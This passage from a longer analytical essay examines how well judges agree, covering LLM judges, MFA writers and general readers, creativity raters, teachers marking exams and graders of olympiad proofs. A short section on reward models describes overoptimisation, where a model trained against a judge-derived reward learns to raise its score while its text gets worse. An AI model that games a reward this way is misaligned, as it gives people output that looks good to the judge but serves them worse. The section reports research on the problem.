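The film-criticism case shows the same thing in a subjective task. The response compared two Chinese crime dramas and misnamed a main character, calling Liu Huaqiang "Li Tianzhu". The judges gave it 6.10, 5.90 and 5.80. Song and colleagues report that all three identified the error. In the quoted comments, Claude names it and Gemini refers to it, while GPT complains mainly that the essay lacks specific scenes as evidence. Although the essay's insight into crime drama may be a matter of taste, the character's name is a matter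 of fact, so knowledge of the programmes gave the judges a common reason to mark the essay down.

Judges can give similar scores for different reasons. The three judges gave an advertisement for redwood furniture 8.28, 8.35 and 8.40, and Song and colleagues present this as independent recognition of the same strengths and weaknesses. But Claude's main complaint was that the text failed to distinguish the company's sub-brands, while Gemini's was that the writer never resolved a confusion between mahogany and redwood. GPT particularly praised the credible description of the materials. Gemini and GPT thus came close to opposite conclusions about the wood, even though their scores were within 0.05 points of each other.

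Song and colleagues also say that the baseline judges did not penalise the advertisement's technical inaccuracies. But the baseline score for technical accuracy was 4.7, far below the 9.3 for persuasive language, so the judges seem to have noticed the problem without the knowledge stages.

### No human yardstick

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate because they had no human ratings of the responses. They also tested no exact-answer tasks, such as mathematics or programming. The judges were all commercial models, so other models might behave differently.

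The baseline rubric had been tested against people. Wu and colleagues had five trained annotators compare pairs of responses to 300 prompts. With criteria written for each prompt, a ChatGPT judge matched the annotators' preferences 79 per cent of the time and a Claude judge 87 per cent. With criteria that experts had written for each domain as a whole, the figures were 40 and 59 per cent, lower than with a single general rubric (69 and 65 per cent). Expert knowledge in a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee better judgements. It may have to fit the particular task, which supports Song and colleagues' approach, but their rubrics still need to be tested against people.

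Another study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), suggests that agreement between models is a better guide to human opinion on some questions than on others. Five models and three people assessed the same answers to questions about culture. On a verifiable criterion, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, or 88 per cent of the correlation among the people (0.474). On two subjective criteria, the correlation between models and people was only 58 and 66 per cent of that among the people.

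*FinResearchBench II* (2026) reports a more favourable result for financial reports. Three human experts and three models judged 4,052 combinations of a report and a rubric item. The experts were unanimous in 83.4 per cent of cases where the models were unanimous, but in only about 40 per cent of cases where the models were split. Agreement among the models therefore helped predict whether the experts would agree with one another, although two unanimous groups can still reach opposite verdicts. Rubric items about a financial report are also usually narrower than the question of whether a story is good.

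### A preliminary test on reward models

Developers use judges' scores to train other models as well as to rank them. A reward model learns to predict which responses a judge would prefer, and a second model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to favour length or polish, further training will eventually produce worse text with higher scores, a problem called overoptimisation.

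Song and colleagues trained two small reward models, both using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on preferences from the baseline judges and the other on preferences from the knowledge condition. "True quality" peaked after 400 training steps and then declined with the baseline reward model, but didn't decline until step 1,200 with the knowledge one.

The result is promising, but Song and colleagues call it preliminary because it covers one small model and a subset of the tasks. It also doesn't explain why the second reward model lasted longer. Knowledge may have led the judges to focus on substance, or the variety of rubrics may have made the reward harder to exploit, since text that satisfies one set of criteria may not satisfy another. Training a third reward model on varied rubrics without the knowledge stage would help separate these explanations. Since the study had no human ratings, its measure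 of "true quality" was presumably another automatic score, which might share the judges' weaknesses.

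## Whether expertise brings readers and critics closer together

The language-model judges' agreement about literature fell by 0.06 after the knowledge stages, a change too small and uncertain to show that knowledge divides judges of fiction. Studies of people are a better test, because researchers have often asked trained and untrained readers to judge the same work. In the direct comparisons below, trained readers agree more than untrained readers, the opposite of what we would expect if the middle position were right about aesthetic tasks.

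### Writers and general readers on the same excerpts

The clearest evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and paid 28 writers to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were taking or had finished a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. Three language models, all now several generations old, received the same brief as the writers, which contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. For each of 30 authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works.

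Readers then compared one human and one machine excerpt without knowing which was which. In one task they picked the better written of the two. In the other they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to its style. Three of the MFA writers judged each pair, though never their own work. In addition, 19 or 21 members of the public judged each pair, drawn from a pool of 516 British and American readers with college degrees.

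Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges by comparing every pair of them. Adding judges makes a panel's average more reliable but doesn't by itself raise Fleiss' kappa, so agreement among three writers can be compared fairly with agreement among 21 members of the public.

| Task and type of machine text | MFA writers | General readers |
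|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted model | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, prompted model | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

If both excerpts in a pair are equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.67 means that two readers make the same choice about 84 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.12 means they do so about 56 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The first version of the paper used only 131 general readers and found similarly low kappas for them, from 0.07 to 0.22, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual group. Restriction of range can't explain the gap, because both groups read the same pairs.

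Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, add the direction of the preferences. This is almost certainly the same experiment and not a replication. Both papers describe 28 writers and 50 authors, give the same ethics approval number and report the same kappas for the writers, and the 131 general readers in the 2026 paper match the first version of the 2025 one. The table shows how often the majority of each group preferred the machine's excerpt:

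| Task and type of machine text | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted model | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Quality, prompted model | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The writers strongly preferred human prose to the output of a prompted model, so they may have agreed only because they all recognised and disliked a machine-like style. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, and clichés explained part of the link between its scores and readers' preferences. If the researchers calculated kappa from whether a reader chose the first or second excerpt, a general preference for human prose would raise it even if the writers noticed nothing else about a pair.

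The fine-tuned excerpts are a good test of this explanation. The program flagged only 3 per cent of them, and the writers chose the machine's version roughly six times in ten. Judges who chose it that often regardless of the pair would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, a kappa of at most 0.04. The writers' kappa for quality was 0.67, higher than before, so they must have been responding to much the same things in particular excerpts.

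That 0.67 rests on few texts. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which appeared in three pairs, so one very good or very bad excerpt could have decided the judgments in all three. Even so, this is strong evidence against the claim that knowledge of an art generally makes its judges agree less.

### The reasons readers gave

Both groups had to explain their choices in a few sentences. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised or easy to follow. They often called an excerpt moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. One reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

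The writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what a detail revealed about a character, and whether the metaphors served the theme. They marked down prose that repeated itself or sounded affected.

Sometimes the writers independently noticed the same fault. Two objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much. In another pair, two of the three readers found a metaphor about uncooked spaghetti awkward. This seems more meaningful than the agreement about the redwood advertisement, which the model judges scored almost identically for conflicting reasons. But the researchers selected these examples, so the examples can't show how often the writers' reasons matched.

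Judges can also agree because they applied a standard they later regret. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had preferred a machine's excerpt. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps passing over something more unusual. If many of the writers did that, some of their agreement came from judging mainly by readability, which this writer considered a mistake. But people who have just learned that they preferred a machine's writing have a motive to revise their standards.

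### Experts without a rubric

The 28 writers came from similar courses, so judgements from other experts are useful too. Psychologists who study creativity have collected such judgements since the early 1980s, using Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique. Researchers gather a set of poems, stories or collages and ask people with experience in the field, such as poets or teachers of writing, to rate how creative each one is. The experts work alone, without a rubric or a definition of creativity, and rate the works relative to one another.

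Amabile's rationale was that a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. Spangher and colleagues quote this definition from her 2012 article with Julianna Pillemer. The definition resembles Hume's joint verdict of true judges. But if expert agreement defines creativity, the experts can't all be wrong about it. The definition gives researchers something to measure, but it can't be evidence that the measurement is valid.

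In 2004, John Baer, James Kaufman and Claudia Gentile tested whether experts would agree without criteria when judging teenagers' essays, poems and stories. The pieces came from different assignments, whereas earlier studies had usually asked everyone to write to the same instructions. According to Spangher and colleagues, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement".

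This is hard to reconcile with the middle position. The model judges in the 2026 experiment disagreed much more when they no longer shared a rubric, but these experts never had one, and creative writing is supposed to be a field without common standards. The result fits the earlier evidence that people can share unwritten standards.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the experts' agreement. Teenagers differ greatly in how well they write, and a wide range of quality raises the correlation between judges. The experts also judged only how creative the poems were. Ruth and Omar might both rate a poem as highly creative even if only Ruth would want to read it again.

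*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer et al., 2008) compared ratings of 205 poems by 10 experts and 106 non-experts. The non-experts were inconsistent with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. The gap between the two groups seems smaller for fiction. Experts' and novices' average ratings of short stories by students correlated at 0.71, although the experts were again far more consistent with one another.

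Some experience seems to help. Gifted young writers agreed with one another acceptably well, and their ratings followed the experts' closely. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed such comparisons in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be poor judges of creativity, but that "quasi-experts", who know a field but are not at the top of it, may be a reasonable compromise. If agreement rises by stages from novices to experts, the pattern fits Hume's expectation much better than it fits the middle position.

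### Why a panel can look better than its members

Claims of extremely high agreement usually describe a panel's average. Expert panels using Amabile's technique tend to have a coefficient alpha above 0.70, and often above 0.90. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of an average, R, to the typical correlation between two judges, r, and the number of judges, k:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

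This is the earlier formula for panels, rewritten to require only the correlation between judges. Averaging still shrinks whatever the judges do not share.

An example with invented correlations and the panel sizes from the poetry study shows how panel size affects reliability. If two experts typically correlate at 0.30, the average of ten experts has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. If two novices typically correlate at only 0.10, the average of 106 novices has a reliability of 10.6 / 11.5, or 0.92. The novices look more reliable, even though any two of them barely agree. The average of ten novices would have a reliability of only 1 / 1.9, or 0.53. Anyone comparing experts with lay readers therefore has to use panels of equal size or convert the figures back to single judges.

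The experts' agreement looks less extraordinary when a panel's alpha is converted back to the correlation between two judges. For a panel of ten, an alpha of 0.70 implies that two experts correlate at about 0.19, and an alpha of 0.90 implies about 0.47. Journal referees, whose disagreements have long worried scientists, had a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 in the analysis by Bornmann and colleagues. If ten such referees read every paper, their combined ratings would have a reliability of about 0.84. Judges of poetry appear to agree more than judges of science partly because studies of poetry report reliability for whole panels, while studies of peer review report it for individual referees.

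The formula also implies that a magazine unable to pay experts could get a stable ranking by averaging the ratings of enough general readers. But if those readers share a preference for easy prose, averaging won't remove it.

### Where experts agree only modestly

When researchers report single judges, expert agreement on fiction is often moderate at best. In 2024, Chakrabarty and other colleagues published *Art or Artifice?*, a study in which experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creative quality to 48 stories. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and language models had written the other 36. Three experts, including professors of writing and literary agents, judged each one. Spangher and colleagues list some of the kappas:

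| What the test assessed | Kappa among the experts |
|---|---|
| Theme | 0.66 |
| Voice | 0.44 |
| Originality | 0.40–0.41 |
| Structure, pacing | 0.39 |
| Setting | 0.33 |
| Character | 0.31 |
| Coherence, exposition | 0.27 |

The experts agreed less on whether a story was coherent than on whether it was original, although one might expect more agreement about craft than about originality. Agreement was even lower in another study that Spangher and colleagues list, in which seven experts rated the quality of arguments and had an alpha of 0.22 or less, though argument might seem a more codified skill than fiction.

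Asking fourteen separate questions may have lowered agreement. Two experts might agree that a story fails but disagree about whether the problem is its pacing or its structure. Amabile's experts gave one overall rating, so they never had to say why a work failed. Zou and Xu (2026) make the related objection that a rubric fixes the dimensions of quality in advance, while a good creative work can succeed on one that nobody anticipated.

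High agreement coefficients need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual expressions. Mean agreement was 0.78 on whether an expression was novel and 0.72 on whether it made sense in context. These figures are free-marginal kappas, which treat both labels as equally likely by chance. Saakyan and colleagues chose this measure because ordinary kappa can be very low when a label is rare, and the writers called only 7 per cent of expressions novel.

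The choice makes a large difference. With two labels, a free-marginal kappa of 0.78 means that two writers matched on 89 per cent of expressions. But two people who each labelled a random 7 per cent as novel would match on 0.93² + 0.07² = 87 per cent. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.15. The estimate is rough because 0.78 is an average over ten batches of passages. The writers clearly agreed that most expressions were unremarkable, but it is much less clear that they admired the same ones.

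*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites similar findings, such as the wide variation among language researchers who rated the novelty of research ideas. It concludes that disagreement is a structural property of creative evaluation rather than noise. Low agreement alone can't justify that conclusion, since careless experts would also disagree. A low kappa among experts also doesn't show that expertise reduces agreement. The general readers in the imitation experiment had kappas from 0.08 to 0.26, so if novices resembled them, even experts with kappas from 0.27 to 0.66 would agree more than novices.

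Experts with different jobs can also reach opposite decisions. Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps* won the American National Book Award. In 1975 Chuck Ross submitted retyped material from it to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin turned it down, although its letter said that several people there had admired the writing and style. The prize jury and the publisher may have agreed about the prose, since a publisher also has to consider whether a book will sell.

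### Experts against the public

Experts may agree closely with one another and still disagree with everyone else. This nearly happened with the prompted excerpts, where a majority of the writers preferred the human version for quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs, while a majority of the general readers did so in only 44 per cent.

After fine-tuning, the two groups chose the machine's excerpt at similar rates, 62.2 and 68.9 per cent, but they may not have chosen it in the same pairs. With these percentages, the two majorities could have matched on between 31 and 93 per cent of the pairs. A gap in the rates also appeared again with the larger sample of general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio in favour of the fine-tuned excerpts of 5.42 for these readers and 1.87 for the writers, where 1 would mean no preference.

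Such gaps may arise because the groups attend to different things. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tested this on five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, including sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, based on how the stories' features differed. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions for each reader and grouped readers with similar patterns.

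The grouping procedure, which had no information about anyone's expertise, produced two groups. One, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence complexity, readability and range of vocabulary. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were split between the two, as one would expect if training gradually changes what people notice.

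The result fits the explanations that readers gave in the imitation experiment, but it is weakened by the small number of experts and by differences in what people read. Only 13 of the 101 readers were professional critics or writers, and the experts and lay readers judged different texts. The largest group of lay readers compared film synopses by ordinary people with those of a small language model, while one set of experts compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read, so the differences between the two profiles may partly reflect differences between the texts.

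Similar profiles also don't guarantee similar verdicts. A profile shows how much a feature matters to a reader, but not whether the reader likes it. If Ruth loves long sentences and Omar hates them, sentence length will be important in both profiles, but Ruth and Omar will rank the stories in opposite orders. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction of preference from the average features of the texts each group favoured, which doesn't show how readers within a group differed. Their study is stronger evidence that experts and the public judge by different features than it is that experts agree with one another.

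### Why trained readers might agree more

Writing courses may teach a common taste. The 28 writers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and came mostly from a few leading programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who wrote that the slogan of such programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Graduates from the same period might agree closely with each other, yet the two groups might prefer different excerpts.

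Such agreement could reflect shared insight or only shared habit, and a dislike of clichés could be some of both. Researchers could test for shared habit by giving the same pairs to experts with other backgrounds, such as editors of romance novels or critics from another country. If agreement were high within each group but low between groups, each group's shared taste would be the likely cause.

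Another possibility is that trained readers notice more differences between texts. General readers who see no important difference between two excerpts have to guess, and their guesses won't reliably agree. The imitation experiment offers some support for this. The writers' verdicts on style and quality correlated at 0.64 when the machine text came from a prompted model, and at 0.39 when it came from a fine-tuned one. For general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Once the obvious signs of machine prose were gone, the writers seem to have separated style from quality more than general readers did.

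Low agreement among general readers doesn't prove that they were guessing, because firm tastes that differed from person to person would produce the same kappas. The general readers may also have taken less care, since they earned about $15 an hour while the writers received $75 or $100 for every ten pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which removes the worst inattention but not ordinary haste. Asking both groups to judge the pairs again would help distinguish firm tastes from guessing or haste.

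Neither explanation settles what would happen with works closer in quality. Every pair in the imitation experiment matched a human excerpt with a machine one, so no reader had to choose between two good human excerpts. In the dataset from *Art or Artifice?*, Marco and colleagues found that experts favoured machine stories over human ones only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet agreement among the same experts on individual tests was as low as a kappa of 0.27. They agreed almost completely about which stories belonged in the magazine, but much less about what was right or wrong with each one. Hume predicted something similar when he said that differences of temperament would not make people confuse beauty with deformity.

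Agreement may also depend on the writer. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts assessed very short stories in Spanish and agreed more about two by an experienced author than about two by a beginner. Among the language-model judges, by contrast, agreement was generally lower for the better writers. The experts' result may reflect those particular stories, since there were only two by each author.

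The middle position could therefore still be right about experienced critics choosing among good works. Most of the trained readers in the imitation experiment were near the start of their careers and had recently learned the same examples and vocabulary in a course. Later, one may edit a magazine of experimental fiction while another reviews thrillers, and each will learn things the other doesn't. A study that followed the same people from their first writing class through twenty years of work might find agreement rises at first and then falls.

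## Why exact-answer tasks also produce disagreement

Agreement among trained readers of fiction needs an explanation because nobody can look up which of two stories is better. But 17 × 24 has one correct answer, so two teachers marking a pupil's work can't put a disagreement about it down to taste. As with Einhorn's two pathologists, if they disagree, something is wrong with a teacher, the question or the answer key.

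More knowledge should therefore bring the judges together. Suppose each of two judges reaches the wrong verdict on a right-or-wrong item with probability e, and their slips are unrelated. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e².

If each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of the items. If training cuts the error rate to 5 per cent, they agree on about 90 per cent.

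The formula doesn't apply when judges make the same mistakes. The number 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1, but suppose every beginner in a group believes it is slightly smaller. They will all mark the correct answer wrong and so agree perfectly. If half of them then learn the truth, two judges picked at random will match only about half the time, and agreement won't return to 100 per cent until the rest learn it too. So even in mathematics, knowledge that reaches some judges before others can lower agreement for a while.

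### One geometry paper and more than a hundred marks

The American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott compared subjects in 1912 and 1913 by having large numbers of high-school teachers mark the same examination papers out of 100. Starch (1919), in *Educational Psychology*, summarised the results:

| Paper | Teachers | Lowest and highest marks | Half the marks fell within |
|---|---|---|---|
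| English, first paper | 142 | 64 and 98 | 4.0 points of the median |
| English, second paper | 142 | 50 and 98 | 4.8 points |
| Geometry | 118 | 28 and 92 | 7.8 points |
| History | 70 | 43 and 90 | 7.1 points |

With the usual pass mark of 70, the same geometry pupil could have passed easily or failed badly, depending on who marked the paper. The geometry marks had the widest range, even though fewer teachers marked that paper than the English ones and a range tends to widen with more markers. (The caption to Starch's chart gives a slightly different number of geometry teachers, 114, but the difference is too small to matter.)

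Starch and Elliott had expected teachers to agree more when marking mathematics than when marking English, according to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking. They suggested that some of the geometry teachers had taken marks off for the script's untidy appearance while others ignored it. If so, the teachers agreed less because only some of them used this surface cue.

They also thought that teachers might have different standards because their schools did. Starch later found little evidence of this. He had ten instructors from one university department mark ten English papers. Their marks deviated from a paper's average by 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.4 points for the two English papers that teachers at 142 schools had marked. Adjusting for each instructor's overall severity reduced the deviation only to 4.3 points. In another test, teachers marked their own papers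 a second time without seeing their first marks. After a similar adjustment, the deviation between the two rounds was 1.75 points.

Starch subtracted 1.75 from 4.3 and attributed the remaining 2.55 points to teachers giving different credit or penalties for the same fact or error. This probably understates the effect, because he subtracted average deviations, which don't add the way variances do. If the deviations are proportional to standard deviations, the remainder, which corresponds to the personal component, is √(4.3² − 1.75²), or about 3.9 points.

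That breakdown comes mainly from English, but geometry teachers could easily differ in the same way. Suppose a pupil states a correct theorem but applies it to the wrong triangle. Teachers who know geometry well enough to see both what is right and what is wrong could still disagree about how many marks to take off.

The comparison between subjects is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single geometry script. Among Starch's ten English papers, instructors' marks for the weakest ranged from 20 to 68, but those for one of the best ranged only from 81 to 93. If the geometry script was full of half-finished arguments, teachers would have disagreed about it more than about a good one. The experiment shows that marks in mathematics can vary widely, but it doesn't show that mathematics is generally harder to mark than English.

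### Checking an answer and giving credit for a method

Much of the difficulty arises because mathematics examiners usually do two jobs. They check the final answer, which is an exact-answer task, and they decide how much an incomplete or unusual argument is worth, which belongs to a codified domain.

A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only solution is a = b = 1, which a contestant might guess quickly. Every examiner can confirm the answer, but nearly all the marks depend on the proof that no other pair works.

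Instructions for automatic graders separate checking the final answer from judging the method. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs a language model to accept only the correct final answer but to allow other ways of reaching it, and describes the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, partly because nobody knew how closely correct final answers were related to correct proofs.

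A marking scheme shows where judgement enters. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give one for a problem about the roots of a polynomial from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Out of seven points, it awards:

- one for reducing the problem to a simpler case;
- two for showing that two related polynomials must both have a zero coefficient in the same position;
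- two for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- two for proving that such a polynomial can't have only real, distinct roots.

The marking scheme limits the total to five points if the last step is flawed, and deducts one point for a "minor" gap. Two examiners may agree on which line of a proof is missing but disagree on whether the gap is minor. A third may read a correct proof that never mentions the zero coefficients, and will have to decide which steps of the scheme it corresponds to.

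### How closely experts grade proofs

Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three language models attempt each one, producing 435 proofs. Five people with experience of national olympiads or the similarly difficult Putnam competition graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Before starting, they practised together and settled rules for awkward cases. They also had a marking scheme for each problem, drafted by a language model from known solutions. The experts considered about 85 per cent of these schemes reasonable.

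Two or more experts graded 41 per cent of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. In the remaining one in eight cases, experts with the same scheme and shared training differed by at least two points and had to settle the score by discussion.

That is probably good agreement for such hard material, but the measure is lenient, since one point out of seven is about 14 marks out of 100. Many of the proofs were also poor. Even the best of the three models scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30 per cent of the problems, and two graders who both give mostly low scores will often be within a point of each other by chance. Without a chance-corrected coefficient, it is hard to say how much of the 87.5 per cent is due to close reading.

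Asking graders only for "correct" or "incorrect" might reduce disagreement, but it would hide the difference between a nearly complete proof and a hopeless one. In a second test, Ma and colleagues used automatic graders to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs chosen by a grader that gave only right-or-wrong verdicts averaged 2.48 points on the human scale. A grader that scored from 0 to 7 chose proofs averaging 4.14, close to 4.62, the highest average possible according to the human scores.

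### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues also tested what a language model needs to grade as the experts do. They gave six models the same proofs with different supporting material. This table shows how often three of the models came within one point of the expert score:

| What the model received besides the proof | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 49.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
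| A reference solution | 65.3% | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| A marking scheme | 72.8% | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 73.2% | 66.4% |

Much stronger models have since appeared, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. When the models had only the problem to grade against, they were too generous. o3 overscored the weakest proofs (those the experts scored 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points, presumably because it couldn't tell how far a plausible argument was from a complete one.

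A correct solution helped o3 and GPT-5 but made no clear difference to DeepSeek-R1. A marking scheme, which contains the main steps of the solution and what each is worth, helped all three more. Providing both was slightly better than the scheme alone for o3 but led to a larger average error for the other five models, though some of these differences are within the margin of error.

Part of the scheme's value comes from mathematical knowledge and part from convention. To separate them, Ma and colleagues replaced the scheme with another that the same model had produced from the same instructions. Although o3 still had the correct solution, its scores moved further from the experts'. The two schemes described the same mathematics but evidently distributed the credit differently. Some of the agreement between o3 and the experts therefore came from using the same scheme, even though the experts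 had instructions not to treat it as a rigid checklist. Shared headings had the same effect on the model judges in the 2026 knowledge experiment.

Strict instructions to follow the scheme reduced the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.34 to 1.23 points but raised that of o3 from 0.96 to 1.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that o3 understood enough mathematics to recognise a valid alternative, while a weaker grader with the same freedom gave credit too easily. If so, knowledge and strict rules can partly substitute for each other.

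Splitting a grading task into smaller steps can make it less accurate. When o3 listed a proof's errors before scoring it, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.07 points. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for essays, biology answers and other open-ended responses. Giving the model a single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline graders, but splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently worked less well.

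Averaging five grading runs reduced o3's root-mean-square error slightly, from 1.265 to 1.169 points. If the runs' random errors were independent, averaging would remove four-fifths of their variance, which implies that random error made up only about 18 per cent of a single run's squared error. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages over problems. Repeating the task more times would not reduce the rest of the error.

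Some of those stable errors resemble errors in other fields, because mathematical proofs also have surface cues that can mislead a grader. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which the grader had disagreed with the experts. It sometimes gave proofs credit for matching the marking scheme's layout or using sophisticated methods, even when the central claim was false. In other cases it penalised one flaw twice.

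### Judges who don't know the answer

A reference answer helps a judge more when the question has a short factual answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) compared language-model judges with people who had labelled 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. A judge could agree well with the people overall but do badly on the questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person was a simple remedy. A small model given good human-written references agreed with the people more than a much stronger model given references written by a language model.

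Exact-answer tasks have a correct answer, but a judge who doesn't know it can't check responses against it. The judge has to go by how convincing a response sounds, and different judges may be convinced by different things. Providing a reference answer makes the task much easier, because the judge only has to compare the response with the reference.

A judge that grades against a reference answer relies on whoever wrote it to have got it right. If the reference is wrong, a small model that couldn't have solved the problem is unlikely to notice, and it will reject correct responses because they don't match. A more knowledgeable judge might notice the error and accept those responses, which would lower the panel's agreement even though its verdict is correct.

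The question can also be at fault. "A right-angled triangle has sides of 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" has two correct answers. The third side is 5 if it is the longest, and √7 if the side of length 4 is the longest. Examiners who rely on an answer key that lists only 5 will all mark √7 wrong, while an examiner who works through the problem will accept it. An official who monitors marking only by agreement may then conclude that this examiner needs retraining.

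### Wrong keys that everyone follows

Faulty answer keys are common even in tests that specialists have prepared carefully. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. An error can be in a problem's wording as well as its answer, so the share of official answers that were wrong may be lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many marks changed.

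SWE-bench Verified measures whether language models can fix faults in real software. A program judges each attempted repair by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. About 82 of those problems had flawed tests, which is about 16 per cent of the full benchmark of 500. The true share could be higher, because the other 362 problems were not audited, but it is probably well below 59 per cent, because tests that reject correct work are especially common among problems that models fail.

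Before these corrections, measuring agreement would not have revealed most of the problems. Laboratories that run the same flawed test on the same repair will normally get the same verdict, as Ruth and Omar did with their misprinted answer key. Mechanical checking removes differences between judges by replacing their judgment with that of the person who wrote the test, whose mistakes then become part of the shared component S.

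Even a correct key doesn't settle which of several right solutions people will prefer, as with the forum answers discussed earlier.

### Are facts easier to agree about than opinions?

Two studies of language-model judges from early 2026 seem to have opposite results. Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, also tested whether a judge's opinion stays the same when the scoring scale changes. Six models scored the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. If a model's opinion stays the same, its three sets of scores should match after conversion to a common range.

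Scores for toxic language nearly agreed across scales, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.949. For the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, the average was only 0.740, ranging from 0.479 for the small model Mistral to 0.868 for Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent on subjective tasks.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write their own criteria for four kinds of text and then score examples. To test whether criteria transfer between models, they gave all five the criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written. The models agreed fairly well on replies in everyday conversation but hardly at all on summaries of biomedical papers. Siro and colleagues conclude that models are reliable judges of language but unreliable where a task requires facts and specialist knowledge.

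The results are easier to compare as agreement between two individual judges. Li and colleagues reported the reliability of a six-model panel on the 0–5 scale, so their figures below are converted using the earlier formula. Siro and colleagues' figures seem to describe individual judges already, and each range covers all the criteria.

| Material | How the study classes it | Agreement between two models |
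|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (Li) | objective-like | about 0.84 |
| Toxic language (Li) | objective-like | about 0.81 |
| Moral choices (Li) | mixed, normative | about 0.79 |
| Questions about misconceptions (Li) | mixed, knowledge | about 0.43 |
| Open-ended questions (Li) | subjective | about 0.22 |
| News summaries (Li) | subjective | about 0.18 |
| Conversation (Siro) | conversational | 0.40 to 0.81 |
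| Biomedical summaries (Siro) | knowledge-intensive | −0.02 to 0.19 |

Part of the conflict is only about labels. Both studies found that models had trouble with SummEval, a set of news summaries, but Li and colleagues class it as subjective, while Siro and colleagues say it requires factual reasoning or domain knowledge. Both descriptions are partly right, because SummEval's human ratings cover fluency and relevance as well as consistency.

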